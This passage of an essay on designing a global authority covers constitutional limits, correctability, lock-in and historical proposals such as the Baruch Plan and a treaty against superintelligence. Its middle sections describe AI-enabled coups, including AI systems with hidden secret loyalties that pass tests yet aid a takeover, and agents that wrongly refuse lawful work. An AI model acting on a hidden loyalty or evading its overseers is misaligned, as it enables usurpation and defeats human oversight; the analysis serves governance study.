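Myerson's argument depends on every regime eventually facing an outside challenge, and a singleton might never face one. Its head would then need voluntary supporters mainly at the beginning, when she has no army and others can still refuse to give her one. Founders should therefore create the body that can dismiss her, and decide how that body will control the troops, before the authority has any.

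The people around her could become a danger too. If the captains share power equally, they prefer a smaller group, because each new member takes a full share. In Myerson's example, the equilibrium size is 18 instead of 30, and it falls to zero if challengers arrive less often than once in 20 years. A real ruling group wouldn't vanish, but without rivals it would have reason to keep shrinking. Myerson adds that military competition often drove states to give more people political rights, because they needed soldiers. A singleton would lack this pressure. The court also protects only those whom its members see as their own. If they all came from three rich regions, the head of the authority could mistreat people elsewhere without losing the court's trust.

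Cooperation is also harder when more states are involved. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, analyze states that share the benefits of a common project, such as defense, and permanently stop cooperating if any state fails to contribute. Under their formula, if each $1 contributed produces $1.10 in benefits and states value next year at 90 percent of this one, at most 11 states can cooperate. If each $1 produces $1.12, any number of states can cooperate, and if it produces $1.05, even two can't. Resisting a global authority would be such a project for nearly 200 states.

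States can create a central authority to punish those that don't contribute, but an authority strong enough to do that may also be able to overwhelm its members. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that it can take more from its members when it is hard for them to leave. Under a singleton, leaving might be impossible.

Finally, people have to hear about a violation and know that others have heard. An authority that controlled the world's communications could keep people in one region from learning of a massacre in another. Founders who want resistance to remain possible should put the communications networks, the newspapers and the authority's police under separate control.

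Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often form out of crises. A catastrophe might persuade rival states to compromise and agree on these limits, but it might also persuade them to give the authority powers they would refuse in calmer times.

### What written limits have achieved

Weingast's theory predicts that a written right will matter when it helps people to act together. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights promised in national constitutions with governments' conduct over about three decades. Some governments kept most of their promises, and others broke so many that Law and Versteeg called their constitutions shams. The comparison measures broken promises, not the text's effect on conduct. A government that promises little can score well while treating people badly, and one that promises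 a lot may score badly but still behave better than it would have without the promises.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Versteeg used data on constitutional rights in 186 countries to test whether adopting a right improves respect for it. They distinguished organizational rights, namely forming unions and political parties, from individual rights, which people can exercise alone, such as free expression and free movement. They expected organizational rights to work better, because a union has members, money and a reason to defend the right to unionize. Countries that adopted organizational rights did tend to respect them more in practice, but the study found no such link for individual rights. In a separate study (2015), Chilton and Versteeg found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture reduced torture.

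These are statistical associations, and a country where unions are already powerful may be more likely to protect them in its constitution. But the pattern fits the theory, since a prisoner under torture has no organization to defend him. Founders could therefore give rights to organizations that would defend those rights, such as associations of laboratories, parties with members in many countries, and a union for the authority's own inspectors. These organizations would also defend their members' interests, however, so an association of laboratories might lobby against justified closures.

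### Money, troops and equipment

Organizations that are supposed to limit an authority need something they can withhold from it. After 1688, the English Parliament made the king's power to discipline his army depend on laws that it usually renewed every year, and it controlled the taxes that paid for the army. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time.

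A global authority could depend on its members in the same way if they collected its taxes and passed them on every quarter. But members who could withhold money to stop a usurper could also withhold it to protect a dangerous laboratory. Capping each member's contribution at 5 percent of the budget would reduce this risk, because one state could do little damage alone and at least ten would have to act together to cut the budget in half. Large reserves would weaken the members' control, since a head with two years of savings has two years to find another source of money. Withholding taxes also wouldn't stop anyone who could send troops to seize them.

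Members could also supply the troops. UN peacekeepers come from national armies, and their governments can call them home. That makes it very hard for a UN official to use them to seize power, but also makes them unreliable. In April 1994, Belgium withdrew its battalion from Rwanda after ten of its soldiers were murdered, just as the genocide was spreading. The battalion was among the best equipped in the UN force. A global authority could reduce this problem by requiring members to give several months' notice before withdrawing troops, unless the court has ruled those troops' orders unlawful.

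Control of equipment works faster than control of money. Around 1960 Britain had American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. This is close to Hurwicz's idea of a mechanical guard, though it still needed two people. A global authority's weapons could require codes from two groups of states and stop working after 30 days without new ones. But technicians who hold the weapons may eventually find a way around the codes, so this safeguard mostly delays them. An enemy could also disarm the authority by destroying the office that issues the codes.

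### People who can refuse an order

In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the government used other commanders.

An officer's decision depends largely on what she expects other officers to do. Suppose she is ordered to arrest the authority's judges as part of a takeover. If she obeys, she gains 1 if the takeover succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. If she refuses, she loses 5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She does better to obey if the chance of success is above 5/11, or about 45 percent. If her home state could protect her, so that she lost only 1 by refusing when the takeover succeeded, that threshold would rise to about 71 percent. But the chance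 of success depends on how many others obey, so officers who hear a rumor that everyone is obeying may obey too, and so make it true.

Clear law can help even if no judge can enforce it. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that if everybody knows the law, and knows that everybody else knows it, administrators can predict how their colleagues will react to an order to violate rights. A global authority could publish a short list of orders that nobody may obey, such as to arrest judges or block an election, and have its administrators rehearse refusing them.

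Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that officials have a reason to disobey unlawful orders if they expect the next government to obey the law and not enforce those orders. For example, a promotion earned by arresting judges is worth little if the next head of the authority cancels it. The argument fails if officials believe there will be no next head, which is another reason to protect elections and fixed terms.

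Apolte models the same decision for judges, police chiefs and commanders whose elected leader begins to break the constitution. The leader needs a critical share of them to follow him and can offer them part of the spoils. Low corruption and a strong separation of powers make it harder to win them over, while public support for the leader makes it easier. Apolte notes that since 1989 most democracies that became autocracies did so through their elected governments rather than military coups. Founders should therefore expect the order to arrest the judges to come from a popular leader with a plausible excuse.

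### Machines that don't need persuading

Taxpayers, soldiers, technicians and clerks can all refuse to help a usurper. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced artificial intelligence could remove this protection, because a small group could use machines for work that now takes the cooperation of many people. They describe three ways in which this might happen:

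1. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey them.
2. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system, so that it appears to serve the institution but helps him when he wants to seize power.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into other systems.

A usurper who still needed farmers and nurses could force them to work if machines had replaced the police, so the argument doesn't require machines that can do every job. The machines would have to be reliable in a crisis and hard to sabotage. They may need human technicians for some time, but those technicians might be few enough to bribe or watch.

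Automation also makes failures happen together. If 1,000 human officers each have an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is practically zero. If 1,000 drones run the same software, with a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 90 percent chance that every drone obeys. Three unrelated systems, each with the same chance of refusing, would lower that figure to 73 percent, which is still much too high.

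*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent machines. It recommends spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. This would preserve some of the dependence on others that automation removes, since several countries could switch off the computers. But a global authority whose task was to control dangerous AI would be tempted to bring the most powerful systems under its own control.

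### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a different answer in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will commit crimes for them if they can get away with it. They worry especially about agents that do the work of government officials, because these would have the government's power without a human official's fear of prosecution.

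For a global authority, this could restore the refusal that automation takes away, and even improve on it, because a drone has no family to threaten and no career to advance. If the drones' software reliably refuses to fire on a lawful protest, all 1,000 drones refuse. But the head of the authority can claim that the protest is unlawful, so somebody has to interpret the law for the machines.

The executive's own lawyers would be a poor choice to interpret the law for AI agents. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, didn't violate the law against torture, and interrogators relied on that advice. Agents that accepted the executive's reading of the law would have relied on it too. If the agents instead use their own judgment, whoever trained them may in effect decide what the law means, and that could be a single company.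 The agents would also make mistakes, and if one wrongly refused to help contain an outbreak, many people could die.

The independent court is the best candidate, but it can't review every drone flight. Agents could follow the court's past rulings in routine matters and ask a judge on duty before doing anything irreversible. Each ruling would carry a digital signature made with keys held by several judges, so that the executive couldn't forge one. This would give the judges a great deal of power, so a usurper would try to replace them before using the machines.

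A usurper could also change the law first. In March 1933, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Its Communist members were under arrest or in hiding, and armed Nazis were in the building during the vote. Agents that followed whatever the current government enacted would have enforced its decrees more thoroughly than human officials did. Founders could give the agents a few limits that no ordinary law can override, including the list of orders that human officers may not obey.

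All of this depends on who can alter the software. If the head of the authority can install an update overnight, she can remove the refusals just before she gives an unlawful order. Updates should therefore require approval from several keyholders and from technicians in different countries, who would first test how the new version responds to unlawful orders. The tests might miss a secret loyalty, because a system built to hide one could refuse every unlawful order in the test and still help with a real takeover. So the authority would be safer if people who can refuse still controlled its weapons, and if the machines could not operate for long without those people.

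## Keep the authority correctable

The safeguards described so far protect the authority's limits from people who want to break them. They help much less if the assembly, the court and most of the officers all agree on a bad policy, or if the founders chose a bad purpose. In those cases, somebody has to be able to change the authority or close it.

### What corrects a bad government today

Help for a badly run country often comes from outside, and Bostrom lists several ways this can happen. A state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade, as Tanzania did in 1979 when its troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. People may emigrate, foreign inventions may gradually arrive, and a more successful society may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom says none of this would work on a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

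Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports free trade and open borders, opposes world government largely for this reason. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that moving is often a better way to choose a government than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. People who move to another country get the government they chose, so they have good reason to learn about it first. Governments also compete for workers and businesses, which discourages them from overtaxing people. Under a world government, people would have no other government to move to, and they could still vote only if it stayed democratic.

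Somin illustrates the danger with a world government that has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but it is 63 percent, so his mistake understates his case.

However, these outside corrections are weaker than he suggests. Fewer than 4 percent of people live outside the country where they were born, and the worst governments often stop people from leaving. North Korea's government has lasted since 1948, even though neighboring South Korea is now far richer. Somin concedes that a world government might give people more choice by removing barriers to migration, though he notes that many governments restrict movement within their own borders.

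His argument is also weaker against an authority with a narrow mandate. If the authority controlled only pathogens and nuclear material, countries would still compete over taxes and schools, and people could still move between them. But nobody could escape its rules on pathogens. If it wrongly banned a harmless kind of vaccine research, no country could do the research and show that the ban was a mistake.

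### Different societies within one order

Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton keep different societies within itself would restore some of the competition that Somin values. The authority could do something similar with its own rules by letting each region add to a common minimum. If one region required more training for laboratory staff and another required better air filters, everyone could compare the two regions' accident records. But no region could safely go below the minimum, because an escaped virus would spread to the others. So the comparison could show which extra precautions work, but not whether the minimum is too strict.

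It is harder to say what would stop the authority from ending this diversity later. Bostrom's suggestion assumes a good singleton, but the protection matters most if the singleton turns bad. Its leaders would then have a reason to target the most successful region first, because its success would make the other regions look badly governed.

Somin doubts that a federal constitution would prevent this. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises, and politicians tend to defend regional rights only when it suits their party. But he grants that federalism has kept many countries less centralized than they would otherwise be.

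The authority could also make regions alike without abolishing any of them. In 1984 the US Congress decided to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. By 1988 every state had raised its drinking age to 21. Founders could forbid the authority to attach conditions like this to its payments. They could also require a region's consent before it loses any power, as the US Constitution does for each state's equal vote in the Senate. But a region with a veto could use it to protect a local tyrant.

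### How long written constitutions last

The best evidence on how to keep a founding document both stable and changeable comes from national constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 of them, from almost every independent state between 1789 and 2006. Their average lifespan was 17 years. The paper estimates that half are gone by age 18 and that only 19 percent reach 50. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have ever reached 100.

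Elkins and his colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a leader who finds the limits inconvenient. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from reelection in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In their account, a leader considers how likely others are to resist and how easily he could change the text legally, and crises make breaking the rules more tempting. In their statistical model, a coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end.

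They found three features that go with a long life:

- Inclusion. Constitutions that the public or an elected convention ratified lasted longer in democracies, though not in dictatorships, where a referendum means little. People who took part are more likely to know what the text says and to defend it.
- Flexibility. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of reaching 50, compared with 13 percent for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer when courts could review laws, perhaps because judges can reinterpret an old text.
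- Specificity. Longer and more detailed constitutions lasted somewhat longer, which surprised the researchers. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that detail makes the rules clearer in a crisis, and that negotiators who can agree on details probably trust one another.

The US Constitution is short and hard to amend, yet it has lasted longer than any other. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked well past the age of 100 and lived to 122. Founders who copied its amendment rule to make their own constitution last would be making the same mistake as someone who took up smoking to live longer.

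The finding about flexibility is less secure than the figures suggest. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) later reported that a country's "amendment culture", meaning how often its people have amended constitutions in the past, predicts constitutional change better than the written rule does. A new global authority would have no such culture, but its founders could try to create one by having the assembly vote on minor amendments every few years, so that changing the mandate became normal before anyone needed a major change.

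A constitution's survival also doesn't show that the government has kept to its purpose. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian throughout, while Colombia changed its form of government several times under a single constitution. Between 1994 and 2004, presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again, and the study counts each of these constitutions as having survived. So some flexible constitutions may last because leaders can legally rewrite the limits on their power and don't need to overthrow the constitution.

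### Six ways to change or end the authority

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because most of the adults alive when it was adopted would be dead by then. Under such a rule, the authority would close unless its supporters won a majority to keep it open.

The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty was set to last 50 years and expired in July 2002. By then, a larger European body with no expiry date had taken over the Community's executive and most of its work. An authority's officials could avoid closure in the same way, by moving their powers to a permanent organization before the deadline. Lawmakers can also remove the deadline. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two did not lapse until 2020.

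Expiry also gives officials a reason to exaggerate a danger, or create one, shortly before the vote. An inspector could leave a risky laboratory open until it had an accident. Founders could reduce the temptation by barring senior officials serving at the time of the vote from holding senior posts afterward, though the authority would lose experienced people. They could also have different powers expire in different years, so that a single scare couldn't get them all renewed.

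A scheduled review is milder, because the authority continues whatever the reviewers find. It gives critics a date to prepare for and lets people fix small faults without threatening to close the authority. The danger is that nothing happens. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider, by 1955, whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. The Assembly agreed that year to hold one "at an appropriate time", but never has. To prevent this, founders could make the meeting automatic and give the reviewers the right to put proposals directly to a vote.

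Amendment rules have to let people repair the mandate without letting a leader rewrite it for her own benefit. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment and a later one has to pass it by two-thirds after an election, so voters have a chance to remove a temporary majority before it can change the constitution. Norwegians have still made 316 amendments since 1814. A global authority could use this procedure to add powers and let a simple majority remove them. Removals should take effect only after a year or two, so that a bloc of states can't abolish inspections just before building a forbidden weapon.

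Some founders put a few clauses beyond amendment, as Germany's constitution does with its protections for human dignity and democracy. If a leader tries to change such a clause, people have a clear signal that something is wrong. But the clause also protects whatever the drafters wanted, which in Fiji's 2013 constitution included immunity provisions. People can also get around the clause by replacing the whole constitution. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to any change, but the drafters of the present constitution declared that nine of the 13 were enough to bring it into effect.

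A right to withdraw would restore some of the freedom to leave that Somin wants to keep. Officials would have to treat members well enough to make them stay, and a tyrant would lose territory. But the state most eager to leave may be the one with the most to hide. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. If a state left the authority and did the same, others might want weapons too, which would restart the arms race that led to the authority. A powerful member could also get inspectors to ignore its laboratories by threatening to leave.

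Letting members leave also raises a problem of definition, because the authority is then supreme only as long as they choose to stay. One compromise is to let a state leave the authority's assembly, budget and police but not its inspections of pathogens and nuclear material. That would protect the state from some abuses while keeping those dangers under control, but it wouldn't help a state whose complaint was about the inspectors.

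Finally, founders can plan how to dissolve the authority. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four new countries, and moving them all to Russia took until 1996. A global authority might leave behind warheads, stocks of viruses, surveillance files and thousands of people who know how to use them. The plan should cover who would guard the weapons, who would destroy the files and who would pay the staff. Officials who are sure of their pensions have less reason to resist closure.

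A plan to dissolve the authority may still fail when the time comes. Since the 1990s the World Health Organization's members have repeatedly postponed destroying the last official stocks of smallpox virus, because some scientists still want them for research. Some people would likewise argue for keeping the surveillance files. If states expected the authority to dissolve, they might also secretly start preparing for the race that would follow.

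### How much repair is worth

Suppose the authority has a chance *h* each year of leaving its purpose, and when it is off its purpose, people have a chance *c* each year of bringing it back. In the long run, departures and repairs balance. If *s* is the share of time it spends on purpose, then

*s* × *h* = (1 − *s*) × *c*, which gives *s* = *c* / (*h* + *c*).

With *h* at 1 percent and *c* at 10 percent, the share is 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91 percent. The authority would typically keep to its purpose for a century, then depart from it for about ten years. The share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the chance of repair raises it as much as halving the chance of departure.

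The rate at which national constitutions end gives a very rough estimate of *h*, if each ending counts as a departure. The I-CONnect blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* quotes estimates from a later book by the same three researchers, in which the yearly risk of a constitution ending peaks at about 2.7 percent at age 15 and falls to about 2 percent by age 50. These figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that half of constitutions have ended by age 18 or 19, which implies an average risk of nearly 4 percent a year. If *h* were 4 percent and *c* were still 10 percent, the authority would be keeping to its stated purpose about 71 percent of the time.

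A ten-year departure can still be disastrous if a pandemic starts during it. In the model, people can also always try again to repair the authority, but a usurper would close the court and cancel the elections. In the next table, *h* stays at 1 percent and *c* at 10 percent, while the share of departures that make repair impossible varies.

| Departures that end all repair | On purpose after 100 years | On purpose after 1,000 years |
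|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 37% |
| All | 37% | less than 0.01% |

If any departures from purpose are permanent, the chance that the authority is still serving its purpose eventually falls toward zero. The difference between the second and third rows is small after a century and very large after a thousand years. Protecting the means of repair therefore matters more for a long-lived authority than preventing ordinary mistakes. Founders should accept an authority that drifts more often if it is also much harder to usurp.

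### Keeping a purpose forever

Founders who know that every unprotected purpose is eventually lost may want to make theirs permanent. Lock-in is a state in which nobody inside or outside an institution can change it or its values any longer. *What is lock-in?* reports that the physicist Jess Riedel applies the term to a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) whose values don't change over time.

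*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how this could happen. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors read the founding texts differently, and AI could remove both causes.

1. The founders would store their goals in digital form, not just as a text but as an AI system that understood in detail what they wanted. Error-correcting codes and many separate copies would keep it from changing.
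2. When a new question came up, officials or other machines would consult the stored system instead of guessing at the founders' intentions.
3. AI workers would do the authority's jobs. If any of them began to drift, others would detect it and replace them with fresh copies of the original.
4. The same systems would suppress rebellions and guard against natural disasters.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years or more if no outside power was strong enough to stop it. They assume that people will have learned to make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. If people haven't, the institution might preserve a mistake in the first copy.

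William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this to world government in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect rapid progress in AI to make a global government more likely, either because one country becomes stronger than all the others combined or because the major powers agree to manage the danger together. Its constitution might last for an extremely long time, because AI could enforce it and the government would have no competing states. They also warn that AI could keep enforcing treaties after both parties have come to regret them.

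Nobody has run an institution this way, so the argument is about what would be technically possible. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays relied on the idea, called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes. Later work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplies much of the missing detail. I expect consulting the stored system to cause the most trouble, because it would have to judge situations its makers never imagined, and its answers would be consistent but might be foolish.

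The means that would stop drift would also preserve a mistaken purpose. People who favor lock-in can point to the table above, where even an authority that loses its means of repair in only one departure in ten is probably off its purpose after a thousand years. People who oppose it can point to Norway's constitution of 1814, which banned Jews from the country and gave the vote mainly to property owners and civil servants. It also barred amendments that contradicted its principles. Norwegians lifted the ban in 1851 and gave all women the vote in 1913. If machines had enforced the principles as the men of 1814 understood them, both changes might have been impossible.

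In the model, lock-in reduces both *h* and *c* to almost nothing, so the authority keeps the purpose its founders chose forever, whether that purpose is good or bad. If the founders are 60 percent sure that they chose well, lock-in looks better than a correctable authority with a 37 percent chance of still keeping to its purpose after a thousand years, but worse than one with an 83 percent chance.

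They could also wait a century before locking in the purpose. If one departure in ten ends all repair, the authority has about a 91 percent chance of still being correctable by then. If experience over that century raised people's confidence in the purpose from 60 to 90 percent, locking it in would have about an 82 percent chance of success (0.91 × 0.90). On these figures waiting is the better choice, and it leaves later generations free to decide against lock-in. It would be the wrong choice if people learned little in that time, or if usurpation were much more likely.

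Founders might instead lock in only the means of correction, such as elections, free movement and the right to amend everything else. This is safer than locking in a goal, but a voting rule can be mistaken too. Norway's first voters were a small minority, and the country improved because they and their successors could change who was allowed to vote.

### A temporary authority or a permanent one

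A permanent authority can plan for dangers that are centuries away, such as asteroids, and no state can hope to outlast it. A temporary one gives its officials less future power to protect and less reason to build machines that would preserve that power. It also limits how long a mistake can last, if the officials actually leave, but it may close while the danger remains.

Suppose the authority closes unless members renew it every 20 years, and each vote has a 10 percent chance of wrongly closing it. Over a century there are four votes before the last year, so the chance of at least one wrong closure is about 34 percent. The harm depends on how quickly people could rebuild the authority. If the risk of catastrophe without it is 0.2 percent a year and rebuilding takes ten years, each wrong closure adds about 2 percentage points of risk. The expected added risk over the century is about 0.8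 percentage points.

In the earlier example where one departure in ten ends all repair, a permanent authority has about a 9 percent chance of being lost for good within a century. If such a loss is as bad as the catastrophe the authority was meant to prevent, renewal votes are worthwhile if they prevent at least about a tenth of those losses. If people could never rebuild the authority after closing it, the expected harm from wrong closures would rise to about 3.4 points, and the votes would have to prevent nearly two-fifths of the losses.

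Founders can give parts of the authority different lifespans. The guards on warheads and virus stocks could be permanent, since their work needs little power over anyone else. The powers to search, arrest and close laboratories could expire every 20 years unless members vote to renew them. If the vote failed, the inspectors would lose any right to use force but could keep their records and training for another ten years, so that the authority would be easier to rebuild if ending those powers turned out to be a mistake.

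## Apply the steps to two proposals

No global authority has ever had the power to stop great powers from using a dangerous technology, but two proposals describe such an authority in some detail. The first, from 1946, dealt with atomic energy. The second, published in November 2025, would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

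### The Atomic Development Authority

After the Second World War, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to draw up an American policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report and is available online at Atomic Archive.

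The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself, because they didn't think it was enough for states to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check. A uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material suitable for bombs. Anybody else who mined uranium would be breaking the law, whatever they meant to do with it. This rule would be easier to enforce than one that depends on motive, which is hard to prove in court.

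States and companies could do the safer work, such as running small research reactors, under license. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contains impurities meant to make it useless for bombs. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible to states and companies, so they gave the Authority a narrower mandate than its monopoly on uranium suggests.

They also knew that new discoveries might make a safe activity dangerous, but they left open whether states, the UN or the Authority itself would then reclassify it. The question was more urgent than they thought. Within three months an American official warned that the public had overestimated denaturing, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from the kind of impure plutonium that reactors produce.

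The consultants' best reason for expecting the Authority to do its job was its staff. They thought that good scientists would rather develop a new source of energy than work as police, and that an engineer who came to give advice would learn more about a reactor than an inspector would. They were probably right, so the plan made inaction through ignorance less likely. But it also made drift more likely, because the same people would be promoting atomic energy and policing it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it was too easy on the industry.

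The Authority would also study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority by examining its budget and conduct, much as congressional committees examine American agencies. They left the details to whoever wrote the charter.

### Spreading the plants

The consultants accepted that the Authority could never defend its plants against the country they stood in, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. Instead, they wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country which seized the plants on its own soil would know that others could do the same. They estimated that the country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, and the seizure itself would be an unmistakable warning.

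This was an early attempt at a self-enforcing limit, since a state would gain little by breaking it if the others responded quickly. Suppose five countries each have a plant that yields enough material for 20 bombs a year. If one country seizes its plant and the others seize theirs a month later, it leads by fewer than two bombs, but if they argue for six months first, it leads by ten.

Alliances could also upset the balance. Suppose the Authority had put one plant in each of the Security Council's five permanent members. In 1946, Britain, France and China's Nationalist government were all closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the Soviet Union could have had one plant against four. Balancing the plants between alliances instead of countries would have been fairer. The UN's other 46 members at the time would have had no plant to seize.

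The consultants meant the balance to protect states even if the UN or the Authority collapsed. It would have given them some protection but would also have left bomb plants in countries that might never have built their own.

### Baruch's changes

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept most of the Authority's functions but added punishment, which he wanted to be as immediate and certain as possible. States would fix penalties in advance for five offenses:

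- having or using an atomic bomb illegally
- having or separating material for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a license

Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be allowed to use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

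Baruch had found a real gap, because the veto would have let the countries most able to build bombs block any UN action against themselves. But removing the veto would only have let the UN decide to punish a country, and Baruch named no force that could carry out the punishment. In 1946 only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union, and nobody could have punished the United States. Acheson later wrote that Moscow could only have understood the proposal as an American threat of war. The consultants' version required less, because each state could respond to a seizure on its own, without a vote.

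### Why the plan failed

The transition to the plan was also unfair to the Soviet Union. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, an advantage that the consultants expected to fade within five to 20 years. The Authority would first survey and control raw materials, which meant sending its geologists into the Soviet Union. The United States would hand over its plants, bombs and secrets in later stages. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan broke down partway, the United States would "be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", a prospect that gave Moscow good reason to refuse.

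Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. His treaty would ban atomic bombs and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, while controls would be worked out separately. The Americans wouldn't give up their bombs without reliable controls, partly because they were sending their soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe. When the commission voted on Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained. It was unwilling to give up its veto and objected that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

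Matching the steps might have helped. The United States could have put its bombs under joint seal while the Soviet Union opened its uranium districts, so that each side risked something at every stage. But perhaps nothing would have worked. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable.

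### The agreement against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its Technical Governance Team has written a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. A later version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

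The draft controls AI through the computing power that companies need to train it. Training is the long calculation that sets the numbers inside an AI model, and its size is measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is slightly below what developers used for some models just behind the leading ones in mid-2025. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so nobody could easily break the ban with a small private cluster.

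Limits like these are easy for inspectors to apply, but they go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

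The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. States would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing research the authority prohibits. Governments could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate, though about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Watching these people would be less intrusive than watching everyone's computers, but if the research ban failed, the authority might want to do both.

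The authority could also change the definition of restricted research without amending the treaty. It needs some flexibility because nobody knows what the next important method will be, but this power would also let it outlaw a field in which researchers already work.

### Two governments in charge

The coalition has two organs. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General. The Council acts only when its members agree, and either of them can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other countries can join the Council later, but until then they can only attend its discussions when invited.

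Having only two members makes decisions easier. If each member had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a decision, at least one would do so 19 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the Security Council's five permanent members. But a government accused of cheating would have a motive to block a decision against it, so its refusal wouldn't be random.

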